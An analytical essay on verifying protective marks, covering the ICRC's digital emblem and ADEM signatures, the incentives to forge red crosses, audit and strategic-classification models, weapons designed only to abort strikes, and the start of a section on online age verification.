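The Whiteflag protocol uses messages instead of beacons. An aid organization posts a message in a standard format, such as one giving the location of a protected site, to a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers hold and that is very hard to alter. Anyone who reads the message can verify who sent it, and the sender can encrypt it so that only chosen parties can read it. Devitt and colleagues, one of whom helped develop Whiteflag, report that it works technically but needs further trials in realistic conditions.

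Whiteflag authenticates a message's sender, not its content. A militia with a verified account can still report that a site where it keeps rockets is a hospital. Devitt and colleagues therefore suggest that recipients weigh each sender's past reliability and look for confirmation from unrelated sources.

### Who signs what

The ICRC's digital emblem is meant to mark computer systems, such as a server that holds patient records. International humanitarian law already forbids parties to a conflict from deleting or encrypting medical data or interfering with medical equipment, but a server can't be marked with a painted emblem the way a hospital roof can. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC consulted states, experts and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement for nearly four years before settling on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). D'Cunha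 and Vignati stress that the emblem is not a security tool. It signals a legal duty to attackers but cannot stop anyone who ignores it.

ADEM depends on digital signatures. An organization keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. It signs a message with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

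Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the format of the signed messages and the rules for checking them. For a hospital, the procedure would run as follows:

1. **Authorization.** An authority, such as the health ministry, signs an endorsement. This links the hospital to its public key and confirms that the hospital may issue emblems. The ministry can restrict which addresses the hospital may mark, how long its emblems may last, and whether it may endorse others, such as its outlying clinics.
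2. **Issue.** The hospital signs an emblem that lists the marked systems by domain name or internet address, with a start date and an expiry date. The sample emblem in the specification lasts about 31 days.
3. **Publication.** The hospital publishes the emblem and its endorsements. A companion draft by Linker (2026) places them in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to turn names into addresses.
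4. **Checking.** Before acting against a server, a military unit looks up its name in the directory, retrieves the emblem and checks the signatures.

The signed list of addresses ties a digital emblem to its bearer. A forger can paint a red cross on any truck, but if an army copies a hospital's digital emblem onto its command server, the emblem still lists only the hospital's addresses, and changing the list would invalidate the signature.

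Under the specification, an emblem for a domain name covers every machine that the name's directory entries point to. Whoever controls those entries could therefore add the address of an unprotected machine without changing the signature. An emblem for a fixed address avoids that problem, but the hospital has to replace it whenever the server's address changes.

### Checking an emblem

Anyone who checks an emblem is a validator. The validator's software first confirms that every signature is correct, that the endorsements form an unbroken chain, that none has expired, and that the emblem stays within the limits each endorser set. It then checks whether the issuing organization has publicly committed itself to its main key, and finally whether other organizations have endorsed it. The result is one of several grades, unless a failed check makes the emblem invalid:

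| Grade | What the validator has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | Only that someone has published the claim |
| Signed | The signatures, dates and limits are in order, but the key could be anyone's |
| Organizational | A named organization has publicly committed itself to the key |
| Endorsed | At least one other organization vouches for the issuer |

All grades except "unsigned" come in a trusted and an untrusted version, depending on whether the validator already trusted one of the keys. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem that is merely signed, with an unknown key. This grade exists for emergencies, when a field hospital has no time for the full setup and has to send its key to the other side separately.

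To commit publicly to its main key, an organization must obtain a website security certificate that contains a fingerprint of that key. The certificate must appear in logs that anyone can inspect, so the organization cannot show different keys to different validators or later deny having used a key.

### Stolen keys and suppressed emblems

A thief who copies the hospital's private key can sign emblems that pass every check. If the ministry limited its endorsement to the hospital's own addresses, the thief can mark only those addresses, but without that limit he could mark an army's servers as protected.

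If the thief has the hospital's main key, the hospital can have the certificate behind it revoked. Validators with an up-to-date revocation list then reject every emblem that depends on that key. Linker recommends the lists that browser makers already distribute for offline use. A military network cut off from the internet for a month would have an old list and keep accepting the stolen key. The specification relies on expiry dates for lesser keys, which the hospital endorsed itself. If the hospital renews those endorsements weekly, a thief can use a stolen key for at most a week.

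Signatures offer less protection against an adversary who invalidates or removes a genuine emblem. Linker acknowledges that an adversary who can tamper with an emblem in transit can invalidate it by changing a single bit. The adversary could also delete it, leaving the validator with no signature to check.

The designers disagree about whether ADEM needs DNSSEC, a system that adds signatures to the directory's answers. In a mailing-list thread about the IETF's *architectural considerations document* (2026), Linker wrote that it does not, because validators have to check an emblem's authorization anyway. Alex Rosenberg, who wrote the document, asked how validators could know without DNSSEC that an emblem was not spoofed. Linker is right about forgery, since nobody can produce a valid emblem just by faking a directory answer. But DNSSEC would help against stripping, because it lets a validator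 confirm that a missing emblem was not removed from the answer.

### Checking without raising an alarm

Suppose a military unit finds a server on an enemy network and wants to check whether it belongs to a hospital before attacking. If the enemy could detect emblem checks, it could watch for them on its own command servers and treat each one as warning of an attack. Attackers would soon stop checking, and the emblem would no longer protect hospitals. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that checks on emblems of the law of war be undetectable. It is a June draft of requirements for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body that writes internet standards. D'Cunha and Vignati point out that painted emblems already have this property, since nobody on the ground can tell when a pilot looks at a red cross.

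Publishing emblems in the DNS partly hides who is checking them. Lookups usually pass through intermediaries that serve many users, so a hospital may learn that someone asked for its emblem but not who. The request could still stand out if hardly anyone else makes one. Fainchtein and colleagues accept checks that some parties can detect, provided that the validator can't be picked out from a large enough group, and they require each design to specify who could detect what.

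Secrecy makes it harder to hold attackers to account. After a strike on a marked system, investigators would want to know whether the attacker had seen the emblem. The draft defines three levels of proof:

- The emblem was available and verifiable at the time.
- In addition, the attacker retrieved it.
- In addition, the attacker verified it, which only the attacker can prove.

An undetectable check leaves the hospital unable to prove that the attacker retrieved the emblem. According to the June draft, an attacker may keep its own record of the retrieval without breaking the secrecy requirement, as long as the hospital and its authorizers have no access to that record. An army could use such records to investigate its own mistakes, but it could also delete them.

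Proof that the emblem was available is still useful because parties to a conflict must check whether their targets bear one. An attacker who struck a visibly marked server either ignored the emblem or failed to look for it. But a criminal court would have to establish what the attacker knew.

Even this lowest level of proof conflicts with the requirement that a hospital be able to remove its emblem, which can attract attacks. In the June draft, removal meant only that a later check finds nothing. A July revision by Fainchtein and colleagues added that nobody should be able to tell afterwards whether the system ever had an emblem. But a hospital needs some trace of its emblem to prove that it was up on the night of an attack. Under the revision, each design must specify when such traces are acceptable. ADEM's public logs do not list the marked systems, but they permanently show that an organization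 registered a key for emblems.

By contrast, Devitt and colleagues want their network to provide a permanent record and undeniable proof of receipt for use in court. That suits aid agencies and armies willing to cooperate with them, but a cyber unit preparing an attack is unlikely to acknowledge receiving the message.

### Where the project stands

On 31 October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the 196 states party to the Geneva Conventions, adopted a resolution by consensus encouraging the ICRC to continue its work on the digital emblem. The resolution does not commit any state to using or respecting the emblem. Technology companies have gone a little further in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge*, promising not to help governments or anyone else carry out cyberattacks on civilians and protected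 objects, and advocating widespread adoption of the emblem.

The IETF working group on digital emblems began work in July 2025. Its charter, in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, requires three documents in strict order, covering requirements, architecture, and a protocol for finding and checking emblems. The group had planned to send the requirements out for final comments in November 2025, but according to slides from the IETF (2026), it was still discussing comments on them at its meeting on 23 July 2026 and was only starting on the architecture. ADEM is one proposal before the group and not yet a standard. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has opened two work items of its own on the subject, and the group has invited it to contribute to the IETF process.

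The ICRC has started testing the emblem. In July 2026 it launched the project's second phase, and *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (Burkhalter, 2026) reports that it also unveiled a prototype. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* supports the new phase and describes the remaining task as testing how people can deploy, find and verify the emblem in practice. Once the technical standards are ready, the ICRC intends to explore with states how to write the emblem into humanitarian law, by amending an existing treaty or adopting new provisions.

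The IETF group's current scope excludes the battlefield cases that matter most for a weapon's exemption classifier. An emblem must identify its bearer by domain name, and the charter rules out work on finding emblems through QR codes, Bluetooth or similar short-range methods. A drone filming an ambulance therefore has no domain name to look up. Linking emblems to vehicles would require something like the location database that Hinck and colleagues propose, or a radio tag that transmits a signed emblem. Storage is an obstacle for tags because a simple one holds about one kilobyte, while a standard website certificate takes up one to two.

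### What a valid emblem proves

A valid, endorsed emblem proves that the holder of a particular key claimed protection for certain addresses, that the claim is current and unaltered, and that a named organization vouches for whoever made it. The claim may still be false, so an attacker has to judge how people are using the system and whether the endorser is honest. A hospital has to judge whether publishing an emblem will make it safer.

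A hospital server can bear a valid emblem and still launch cyberattacks. Linker requires issuers to mark only systems that serve protected purposes alone, but none of the checks can reveal what a server is doing. The ministry could withdraw its endorsement if it knew about the attacks and was willing to act. The attacks don't prove that the hospital is responsible, because intruders often route their operations through other people's machines. Even if the staff are responsible, the law requires a warning before the hospital's protection is treated as lost, whether the signature is valid or revoked. Software that detects both an emblem and hostile traffic should therefore refer the case to a person.

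A dishonest authority is harder to deal with. If a defence ministry endorses its own command servers as medical, every check succeeds. ADEM lets each validator decide whose keys to trust, and Linker suggests that a military unit could rely on the keys of its own state and its allies. But those keys are little help when one side is deciding whether to spare the other's hospitals, which is the situation the emblem exists for, because the enemy's own government will usually have authorized those hospitals.

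A hospital can collect additional endorsements from several organizations, and the software lists which ones endorsed it. An enemy that would not accept a ministry's endorsement might accept one from a neutral charity. The public logs also make it hard for a ministry to deny that a key is its own. Misusing an emblem is an offence, and if investigators later find that a server marked as medical was directing artillery, the ministry's signature is evidence against the ministry.

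Hinck and colleagues would prefer a central, neutral authority, probably the ICRC, and they value the power to revoke every emblem of a party that cheats. D'Cunha and Vignati reject central control because each competent authority needs to decide for itself when and where to display an emblem, as it does with painted emblems. Mass revocation would also punish the wrong people. Suppose a ministry has endorsed 200 real hospitals and 5 command centres. Rejecting the ministry's key removes the authenticated mark from the command centres, but also from the 200 hospitals that are still entitled to protection. The decentralized design seems better for this reason, although it leaves validators with no agreed way to settle disputes about who is cheating.

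An emblem may point attackers who disregard the law to vulnerable targets. Hackers who broke into ICRC servers a few years ago accessed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, according to Seydtaghia's *ICRC launches a digital emblem*. *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection* describes the fear that emblems would make such "soft targets" easier to attack systematically, but reports that the ICRC concluded in a 2022 study that the advantages outweighed the risks.

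That judgement depends on who is attacking. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital network faces 10 attacks a year from forces that might respect an emblem and 40 from criminals. If the emblem deters half of the first group, it prevents 5 attacks. If it also draws 10% more attacks from criminals, it adds 4, and the hospital is slightly better off. At 15% it adds 6, and the hospital is slightly worse off. The added risk is probably small for a public website with "hospital" in its name, and larger for an anonymous back-office server that criminals would otherwise overlook. This supports letting each hospital decide which systems to mark.

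Finally, many protected people and places cannot have a certificate. Ministries don't issue them to families fleeing along a road, and a soldier who has just been wounded is protected before anyone can issue him one. Devitt and colleagues suggest that soldiers could announce a surrender by radio beacon or text message, which would help a unit with working equipment but not an unconscious soldier. An electrical substation that supplies only a hospital is usually protected too, but it currently has no emblem of any kind.

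Fainchtein and colleagues note that most international medical charities mark their buildings with their own logos, even where they could obtain authorization to use the red cross or red crescent. Customary law protects a hospital marked this way if combatants can reasonably understand that the logo stands for medical work. A weapon that spared only buildings with a valid signature would not spare that hospital, so it would still need a classifier that recognizes the logo.

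## How much trust a forgeable mark deserves

Anyone can paint the red cross or charity logo that a weapon relies on. Such a mark can still be good evidence if few people forge it. The number of forgers depends partly on what they gain from the forgery, and therefore on the rule the weapon follows.

### A thousand convoys

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 convoys use a road, of which 100 are medical and 900 military. Of the medical convoys, 95 display a red cross and 5 do not. A share q of the military convoys display a forged one. The probability that a marked convoy is medical is then

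95 / (95 + 900q)

If q is 2%, 18 of the 113 marked convoys carry forged marks, so a marked convoy has an 84% chance of being medical. If q is 20%, 180 convoys carry forged marks and the chance falls to 35%.

Whether a 35% probability that a convoy is medical is enough to spare it depends on the harm of each mistake. If wrongly striking a medical convoy is r times as bad as wrongly sparing a military one, the threshold from the first section becomes 1 / (1 + r). Sparing the convoy does less expected harm whenever the probability is above that threshold.

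| Military convoys that forge | Probability that a marked convoy is medical | Spare if r = 1 (above 50%)? | Spare if r = 3 (above 25%)? | Spare if r = 10 (above 9.1%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 51% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 35% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 17% | No | No | Yes |
| 100% | 9.5% | No | No | Yes |

The mark justifies restraint until forged marks outnumber genuine ones by more than r to 1. With r = 3, that threshold is 285 forgeries, or a q of about 32%. With r = 10, it is 950, but there are only 900 military convoys, so the mark always justifies restraint.

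A high r has a practical advantage, because an army that holds one doesn't need to know q. Estimating q is hard because forgers get noticed when they attack but not when they slip past. The evidence is also easy to misread. If soldiers inspect 40 marked convoys and find 6 forgeries, 15% of the red crosses are false. That corresponds to about 17 forgeries, which is less than 2% of the 900 military convoys, but someone might mistake the 15% for the share of enemy convoys that forge the mark.

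The same formula gives little protection to medical convoys without a mark. If q is 2%, only 5 of the 887 unmarked convoys (0.6%) are medical, and the formula would allow an attack on all 887 even with r = 10.

### Where the law forbids the weighing

The law limits a commander's use of this formula. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* explains that the principle of distinction prohibits indiscriminate attacks and any attack overtly directed at protected people or objects. If a commander knows that a convoy is medical, no value of r makes it a lawful target, however useful its destruction would be. A commander may weigh civilian harm against military advantage only when the target itself is military.

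The formula is also a poor guide to treating convoys as a group. Suppose q is 40% and r is 3. A marked convoy then has a 21% chance of being medical, so the formula favours attacking all 455 of them, including 95 medical ones. But an attacker must do what is feasible to verify that each target is military, and the overall rate of forgery is little evidence of whether a particular convoy is. The same problem applies to unmarked convoys, because the five medical ones among them are as protected as the 95 marked ones.

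A value for r can't replace evidence about a convoy whose status is unclear, but it can help a designer decide how much evidence to demand. The legal rules on doubt don't specify that amount as a number.

### When forgers respond to the rule

So far q has been a fixed number, unaffected by how the weapon treats the mark. Suppose instead that forging a red cross costs a military convoy 1, for paint and a copied beacon, and that being spared is worth 10. If the weapon spares every marked convoy, each military convoy gains 9 by forging. If nothing else restrains them, all 900 will forge the mark, and its reliability will fall from 84% to 9.5%.

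*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his appearance before Jury classifies him, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants to classify him by what he was before the change. Contestant wants to be accepted, so he changes his appearance only if the classifier would otherwise reject him and the least costly change that would get him accepted costs less than acceptance is worth to him.

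"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that wants to admit promising children. The number of books in the parents' home predicts success at school, but if the school uses it to decide admissions, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. A classifier that was accurate on last year's families will then fail on this year's. The school does better if it predicts how families would respond to each possible rule and chooses the one that will be most accurate after they have responded.

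How hard it is to find a good rule depends on what it costs people to change how they appear. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when costs are what they call separable. Roughly, this means that the cost of changing from one appearance to another is the price of the second minus the value of what the person already has. For example, a family going from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard.

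They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some features of spam are hard for spammers to give up. For example, a spammer can get a message past the filter by deleting the link to his malware, but then the message is useless to him. Using rough estimates of how much spammers lose by changing each feature, their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming. By the same reasoning, a classifier for convoys should give most weight to features that a military convoy can't change without defeating its purpose, such as carrying a rocket launcher, and less to features it can easily fake, such as a painted cross.

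Whether a mark deters forgers depends on how much effort it takes to fake, while its fairness to medics depends on how much effort they need to obtain it. Painting an emblem takes both the same effort, say 1 unit. Suppose the weapon also requires three supporting documents, such as a route filed in advance with a neutral body, and each takes a medical convoy 1 unit to obtain and a forger 3 units to fake. The forger now needs 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 units of effort for a benefit worth 10, so he gains nothing by forging, while a medical convoy needs only 3 units more than before. Cryptographic marks are meant to make the difference in effort much larger.

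### Checking some of them

A weapon's owner can also leave the mark cheap and inspect some of the convoys that display it. Suppose a forger who is caught suffers a penalty of 40, on top of losing the 10 he hoped for. If inspectors check a share a of marked convoys and always recognize a forgery, his expected profit is

10 × (1 − a) − 40 × a − 1 = 9 − 50a

This falls to zero at a = 18%, so inspecting fewer than one convoy in five is enough to make forgery pointless, as long as forgers know that the inspections happen.

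The calculation is an instance of a general result in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026). Earlier models let the decision-maker choose only the classifier, so the usual advice was to give less weight to an informative feature that was easy to fake, or to drop it. The paper adds an audit with its own detection rate and penalty. Faking stops when the detection rate multiplied by everything the faker stands to lose (here 10 + 40 = 50) reaches the net gain from faking (here 10 − 1 = 9). The classifier can then use the feature again.

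Audits matter most when the decision-maker can't demand a stronger signal. A lender who distrusts declared savings can require higher ones, until faking them becomes too expensive. But a red cross is either present or absent, so a real ambulance can't display a stronger signal than a forger can. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when a signal is easy to fake and genuine applicants already display the maximum, a classifier alone may recover none of the signal's value, while a perfect and free audit recovers all of it.

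More inspection can reduce accuracy. Suppose inspectors wrongly condemn 5% of the medical convoys they check. At an audit rate of 18%, they check about 17 of the 95 marked medical convoys and condemn about one. At 60%, they check 57 and condemn about three, but the extra checks deter nobody because forgery was already not worthwhile at the lower rate. In the model, accuracy therefore peaks at the lowest rate that deters forgery, provided that deterrence is worth the false accusations.

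The penalty and the detection rate can substitute for each other, so doubling the penalty to 80 would cut the necessary audit rate to 10%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organization that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks. Someone who counts that harm would choose more checks and milder penalties. On a battlefield, where the penalty for a forged mark may be an immediate attack, a false accusation could kill a medical crew.

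The 18% figure also depends on having someone to punish. The convoy that opened the first section was unmanned. If its owners lose nothing when caught except the chance to be spared, the penalty is zero and the required audit rate rises to 90%. Imperfect inspection also raises the required rate. If a drone flying alongside recognizes only half of the forgeries it inspects, it must inspect 36% of marked convoys even when the penalty is 40. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives efficient audit policies for a related problem, leaves noisy or partial verification as an open question.

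Forgers may also have several disguises. If auditors check only medical convoys, a military column can pose as a food delivery. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a forger gives up only when auditors check every profitable disguise heavily enough. With a fixed inspection budget and many overlapping disguises, finding the best way to divide the inspections is NP-hard.

Article 31 of the Second Geneva Convention already provides for audits at sea by giving the parties to a conflict the right to control and search hospital ships. A convoy deep in enemy territory is harder to board than a ship, and a neutral organization would probably have to inspect it.

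Keeping an audit going may be harder than starting one. If an audit rate of 18% deters every forger, all the convoys that inspectors stop will be genuine, and the programme will look like harassment of medics for no benefit. A commander who cancels it will make forgery worthwhile again. The model assumes that the auditor commits to a rate and keeps to it.

### Keeping the rule secret

Hardt and colleagues argue that hiding a rule is not a robust way to stop people from gaming it, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from who is accepted. Secrecy creates a further problem for protective marks, because medics have to know which marks to display. An army that secretly stops honouring a beacon code will catch forgers who use it, but it will also attack ambulances that use it in good faith.

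Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that an organization can end up with more mistakes by hiding its classifier. In their model, people arrive one at a time, and the classifier learns from its mistakes. When people can't see the current rule, they respond to an average of past ones, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In some settings, the worst-case number of mistakes is 1/(1 − γ) times as high as with a public rule, which is ten times as high if γ is 0.9. In other settings, the factor is the number of different original appearances that people can change into the same one.

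Secrecy can hurt a classifier partly because it makes disguises less informative. Someone who knows the rule and can't meet it has no reason to disguise himself, so the classifier receives his real features. If he has to guess the rule, he may disguise himself anyway and hide those features. These are worst-case results, so they don't prove that every secret does harm, and a secret rule used once might well surprise a forger.

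Seeing a convoy before it is disguised helps more than seeing it only afterward. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study how many mistakes a learner makes when each person can choose among k altered appearances. If the learner sees the original appearance first, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of k. If it sees people only after they have changed, the number can grow in proportion to k. When k is 1,000, its base-2 logarithm is about 10. A drone that has followed a convoy from its depot may therefore help more than a better camera at the checkpoint.

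Inspectors should not announce which convoys they will audit, but they gain by announcing how many. If forgers believe that the audit rate is 10% when it is really 18%, they expect a profit of 9 − 50 × 0.10 = 4 and forge anyway. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that a hidden audit deters no better than a public one at the same rate, but they assume that forgers do not overestimate the rate, as frightened forgers might.

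### What stricter tests cost real medics

The three supporting documents stopped forgery, but every medical convoy had to obtain them. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this kind of cost the social burden, defined as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to bear to get it. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, when an institution becomes more accurate than it would be if it ignored manipulation, the social burden also rises. The rule most accurate against forgers imposes the largest burden of any rule worth considering.

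If each of the three required documents imposes a burden of 1 on all 95 marked medical convoys, the total burden is 3 per convoy. If 20 of the convoys serve places with no working telephones, and each document imposes a burden of 4 on them, their total is 12 per convoy, four times that of the others. Milli and colleagues show that the gap in burden between better-placed and worse-placed groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

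If the 20 remote convoys can't get the documents at all, and the weapon treats them as unprotected, the stricter test creates 20 false denials. With r = 3, these are as bad as 60 false grants, so the test is worthwhile only if more than 60 of the 900 military convoys, or 6.7%, would have forged the simpler mark. An army that expects 2% to forge it would do more harm by requiring the documents than by tolerating 18 forgeries.

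Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which changing appearance costs one group more than another. Even a decision-maker who knows both groups' costs, but must apply one rule to everybody, wrongly rejects some members of the group with higher costs and wrongly accepts some members of the other. Subsidizing the group with higher costs often helps, but in some cases the decision-maker responds with a new rule that leaves both groups worse off. For instance, an army might pay for remote clinics' documents and then demand five documents instead of three.

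Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, show that a classifier can accept two groups at the same rate even when members of one group must work much harder to get through. They give the example of Black activists who reword inoffensive posts, or publish them as screenshots, to get past automated moderation, which is work that a count of surviving posts would not measure.

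Audits put less of the burden on people who have little to spare. If the time lost to one inspection counts as a burden of 5 on a medical convoy, 17 inspections add up to about 86, compared with at least 285 for the documents. But an hour's delay at a checkpoint may kill a patient who is bleeding, so the average can mislead here as well.

### The compliance paradox

The more reliably a system spares marked convoys, the more useful a forged mark is to an adversary. In their Lieber Institute essay, White, Kwik and Velenczei call this a compliance paradox, because a military that builds its systems to faithfully respect protected status also makes them easier to exploit. Militaries are then tempted to build systems that give the marks less weight.

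Suppose nervous human gunners honour a red cross 60% of the time. A forged cross is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, compared with 9 if a machine honours every cross. To make forgery unprofitable without audits, the machine would have to honour only one red cross in ten, and so attack 90% of marked medical convoys.

According to the essay, machines may be harder to deceive in one respect, because they feel no fear or pity. But a forger doesn't need to arouse pity in a system that always applies the same rule.

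The essay's answer to the paradox is to treat such deception as perfidy, but the law deters forgers only if they expect to be punished. Suppose a forger loses 400 if convicted of a war crime, and one forger in a hundred is convicted. His expected loss is 4, which is less than the 9 he gains. The prohibition probably prevents more forgery through soldiers who obey it without calculating than through fear of conviction.

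Self-interest may also restrain forgery, since most armies have their own medics. If forgeries pass 285 and the enemy's r is 3, the enemy has reason to stop trusting the red cross, and the forgers' own medical convoys lose their protection. An army's high command may care about that, but the unit that forges keeps the whole gain while medics elsewhere bear most of the loss, and an armed group without ambulances has no such protection to lose.

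Audits look like the better answer where they are possible. Inspecting about 11% of marked convoys is enough to deter forgery when gunners honour the mark 60% of the time, and this rises to 18% with a machine that always honours it. Sparing every marked convoy instead of 60% of them takes only seven more inspections per hundred marked convoys. The paradox is much more serious where inspection is impossible or the forger has little to lose.

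An army can also make a successful forgery less valuable by keeping marked convoys away from the front line while still holding fire on them. If marked convoys must stay several kilometres from military positions, being spared might be worth only 3 to a forger, and an audit rate of about 5% would deter him. The rule inconveniences real medics and occasionally forces them to take a longer road to a hospital, but the army does not attack them.

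### Weapons that can only spare

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that armies have a moral duty to build what they call minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People still choose the target and order the strike. The AI in the weapon can only abort the strike, which it does if it detects something protected in the target area, such as a red cross, a known hospital site or a sign of surrender. They contrast MinAI with more ambitious designs that would work out everything the laws of war permit, including when to kill. Those designs have to interpret much more, and their mistakes can start an attack that no person ordered.

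The proposal is attractive because, given the same orders, a weapon that can only abort a strike will never hit a medical convoy that an ordinary weapon would have spared. Such a weapon might have helped at the Kunduz hospital, if its sensor could recognize the markings.

This reasoning depends on the number of mistaken orders staying the same, though. Suppose planners mistakenly order strikes on 10 medical convoys a year, and the weapon catches 80% of these mistakes and hits 2 convoys. If planners start relying on the weapon and check less carefully, the benefit shrinks. It disappears if they order 50 mistaken strikes a year, because the weapon would then hit 10 convoys.

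The compliance paradox is a harder test. If a red cross can stop a missile in flight, anyone about to be hit has a strong incentive to forge one. Galliott and Scholz anticipate this and reply that forging the mark is perfidy, that planners can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that wide-area surveillance can be used to watch for further attempts. They add that the weapon keeps a log for later review.

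Their most important reply is that the weapon responds only to the *unexpected* presence of something protected. If planners have already seen a red cross on a building and concluded that it is false, the cross will not make the weapon abort. A forged mark that stays in place is therefore likely to work only until someone investigates it. In the convoy example, a forger gains one aborted strike instead of lasting immunity, so the forgery might be worth 2 or 3 instead of 10.

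The condition has two weaknesses. First, a crew can unroll a painted red cross when it hears a missile coming, and the weapon will abort because the mark is unexpected. One aborted strike may be enough for a mobile launcher that needs five minutes to fire and drive away. Second, the condition protects only what planners overlooked. If they saw a hospital's genuine red cross and wrongly dismissed it as a forgery, the mark is no longer unexpected, so the weapon will not abort.

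Galliott and Scholz were also reassured by a 2017 experiment in which altered stop signs failed to fool object detectors, and they doubted that a trick would work across real angles, distances and lighting. The printed shirts and patches described earlier have since weakened their case, although many physical attacks still fail outside the laboratory. Galliott and Scholz recommend open access to the software and training images so that researchers can find and repair weaknesses. Open access fits the evidence against secret rules, but it also helps forgers to practise, as any openly available detector does. Medics need a published list of the marks that stop a weapon from attacking, but they do not need the network's weights.

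Their argument holds up best against the paradox when an aborted strike can be repeated an hour later. If the mark is forged, the attacker then loses only a missile and some time, whereas a mistake about a real hospital kills people. The argument is weakest for targets that need only a few minutes to act.

### Between sparing and striking

Much of the difficulty comes from treating the decision as yes or no. A weapon system can hold fire while it or someone else gathers more information. Similarly, age-checking services ask people who look only slightly over the limit for further proof.

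The simplest response is to delay firing. Devitt and colleagues trace some mistaken hospital strikes to short-notice targeting, which suggests that delay could help. Waiting does almost no harm to a real medical convoy if it can keep driving, but it also lets a forged one keep approaching. The convoy in the first section attacked within minutes, so the defenders would have needed to take cover or move away while they held fire.

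A convoy's response to a warning helps show whether it is really medical. An order to stop or take another road is a minor inconvenience for most medical convoys but may ruin a military convoy's plan. Impostors again face a greater burden than genuine users, and here the weapon's owner creates that difference on the spot. Compliance is stronger evidence that a convoy is medical than refusal is that it is military, because a medical driver may keep going if her radio is broken, she doesn't understand the language or her patient is dying.

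Suppose q is 20%, so that 95 of the 275 marked convoys are medical, and a second, infrared sensor accepts 90% of medical convoys and 20% of military convoys with forged marks. About 86 medical and 36 military convoys pass, and a convoy that passes has a 70% probability of being medical, up from 35% before the check. For a convoy that fails, the probability is only 6%, which is below the threshold even for r = 10. But the failures still include nine or ten medical convoys, a tenth of the medical convoys that displayed the mark, so failing the infrared check is a good reason to look again but a poor reason to fire.

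Human reviewers can get information that the sensors lack, for example by calling the hospital that supposedly sent the convoy. But review is slow. At ten minutes each, the roughly 154 convoys that failed the infrared test would take one reviewer about 26 hours, and an adversary can lengthen the queue by sending more doubtful vehicles.

| Response | Cost to a medical convoy | What a forger can still gain | When it works poorly |
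|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Small if it can keep moving | Time to get closer or escape | The threat is minutes away |
| Warning | A stop or a detour | Notice that someone is suspicious | The crew can't hear, understand or safely comply |
| Second sensor | Some fail the test by mistake | Protection, if the disguise also fools the second sensor | Both sensors depend on the same cue |
| Human review | Waiting for an answer | Time, and a longer queue for everyone else | Reviewers have no new information |

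Delay makes the other three possible, so it makes sense to start with delay and use the second sensor to decide which convoys a person should review first. The designer still has to choose what the system does when time runs out or the connection fails. If it fires by default, an enemy can get an ambulance destroyed just by jamming the link to the reviewer, but if it holds fire, a forger can avoid attack just by stalling.

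## Minors and online age checks

Children online often don't want to be recognized as children, unlike medics, who usually want weapons to recognize them. Protection may stop children from opening accounts, livestreaming or viewing adult content. Most deception in age checks therefore comes from minors hiding their age, often with help from friends or parents. Some adults also pretend to be minors to enter spaces meant for children. There are probably far fewer of these adults, but they can do much more harm.

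Age checks test whether a user is an adult, so research on them calls a child accepted as an adult a "false positive" and an adult turned away a "false negative". These labels are reversed for a system that protects minors, where accepting the child is a false denial of protection and turning away the adult is a false grant.

### Four ways to check an age

The oldest method is self-declaration, in which the user ticks a box or enters a birth date and can easily lie. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" checks wherever children might otherwise see the most harmful content, and self-declaration does not qualify.

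In facial age estimation, software computes an age from a selfie. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, an ongoing test of such software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from face recognition, which compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person. Age estimation needs only one picture, which the service can delete afterwards.

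In a document check, the user submits a passport or driving licence. This counts as authentication only if the service also confirms that the document belongs to the user, usually by comparing its photograph with a selfie. Otherwise a child can use a parent's document. Payment cards and third-party identity apps work in a similar way, because someone else has already checked the holder's age.

The fourth method, inference from behaviour, estimates age from how someone uses an account. YouTube began using it in the United States in August 2025, with signals such as what people search for and watch. To pass as an adult, a child then has to act like one for months rather than for a single selfie.

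| Method | Evidence | How a child can conceal their age | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user's word | A false birth date | Almost none |
| Facial estimation | A picture of a face | A disguise, or an older person's face | Young adults have to prove their age |
| Document check | A record from an authority | A borrowed document | Users reveal who they are |
| Behaviour | Weeks or months of activity | An older person's account | The platform monitors everybody |

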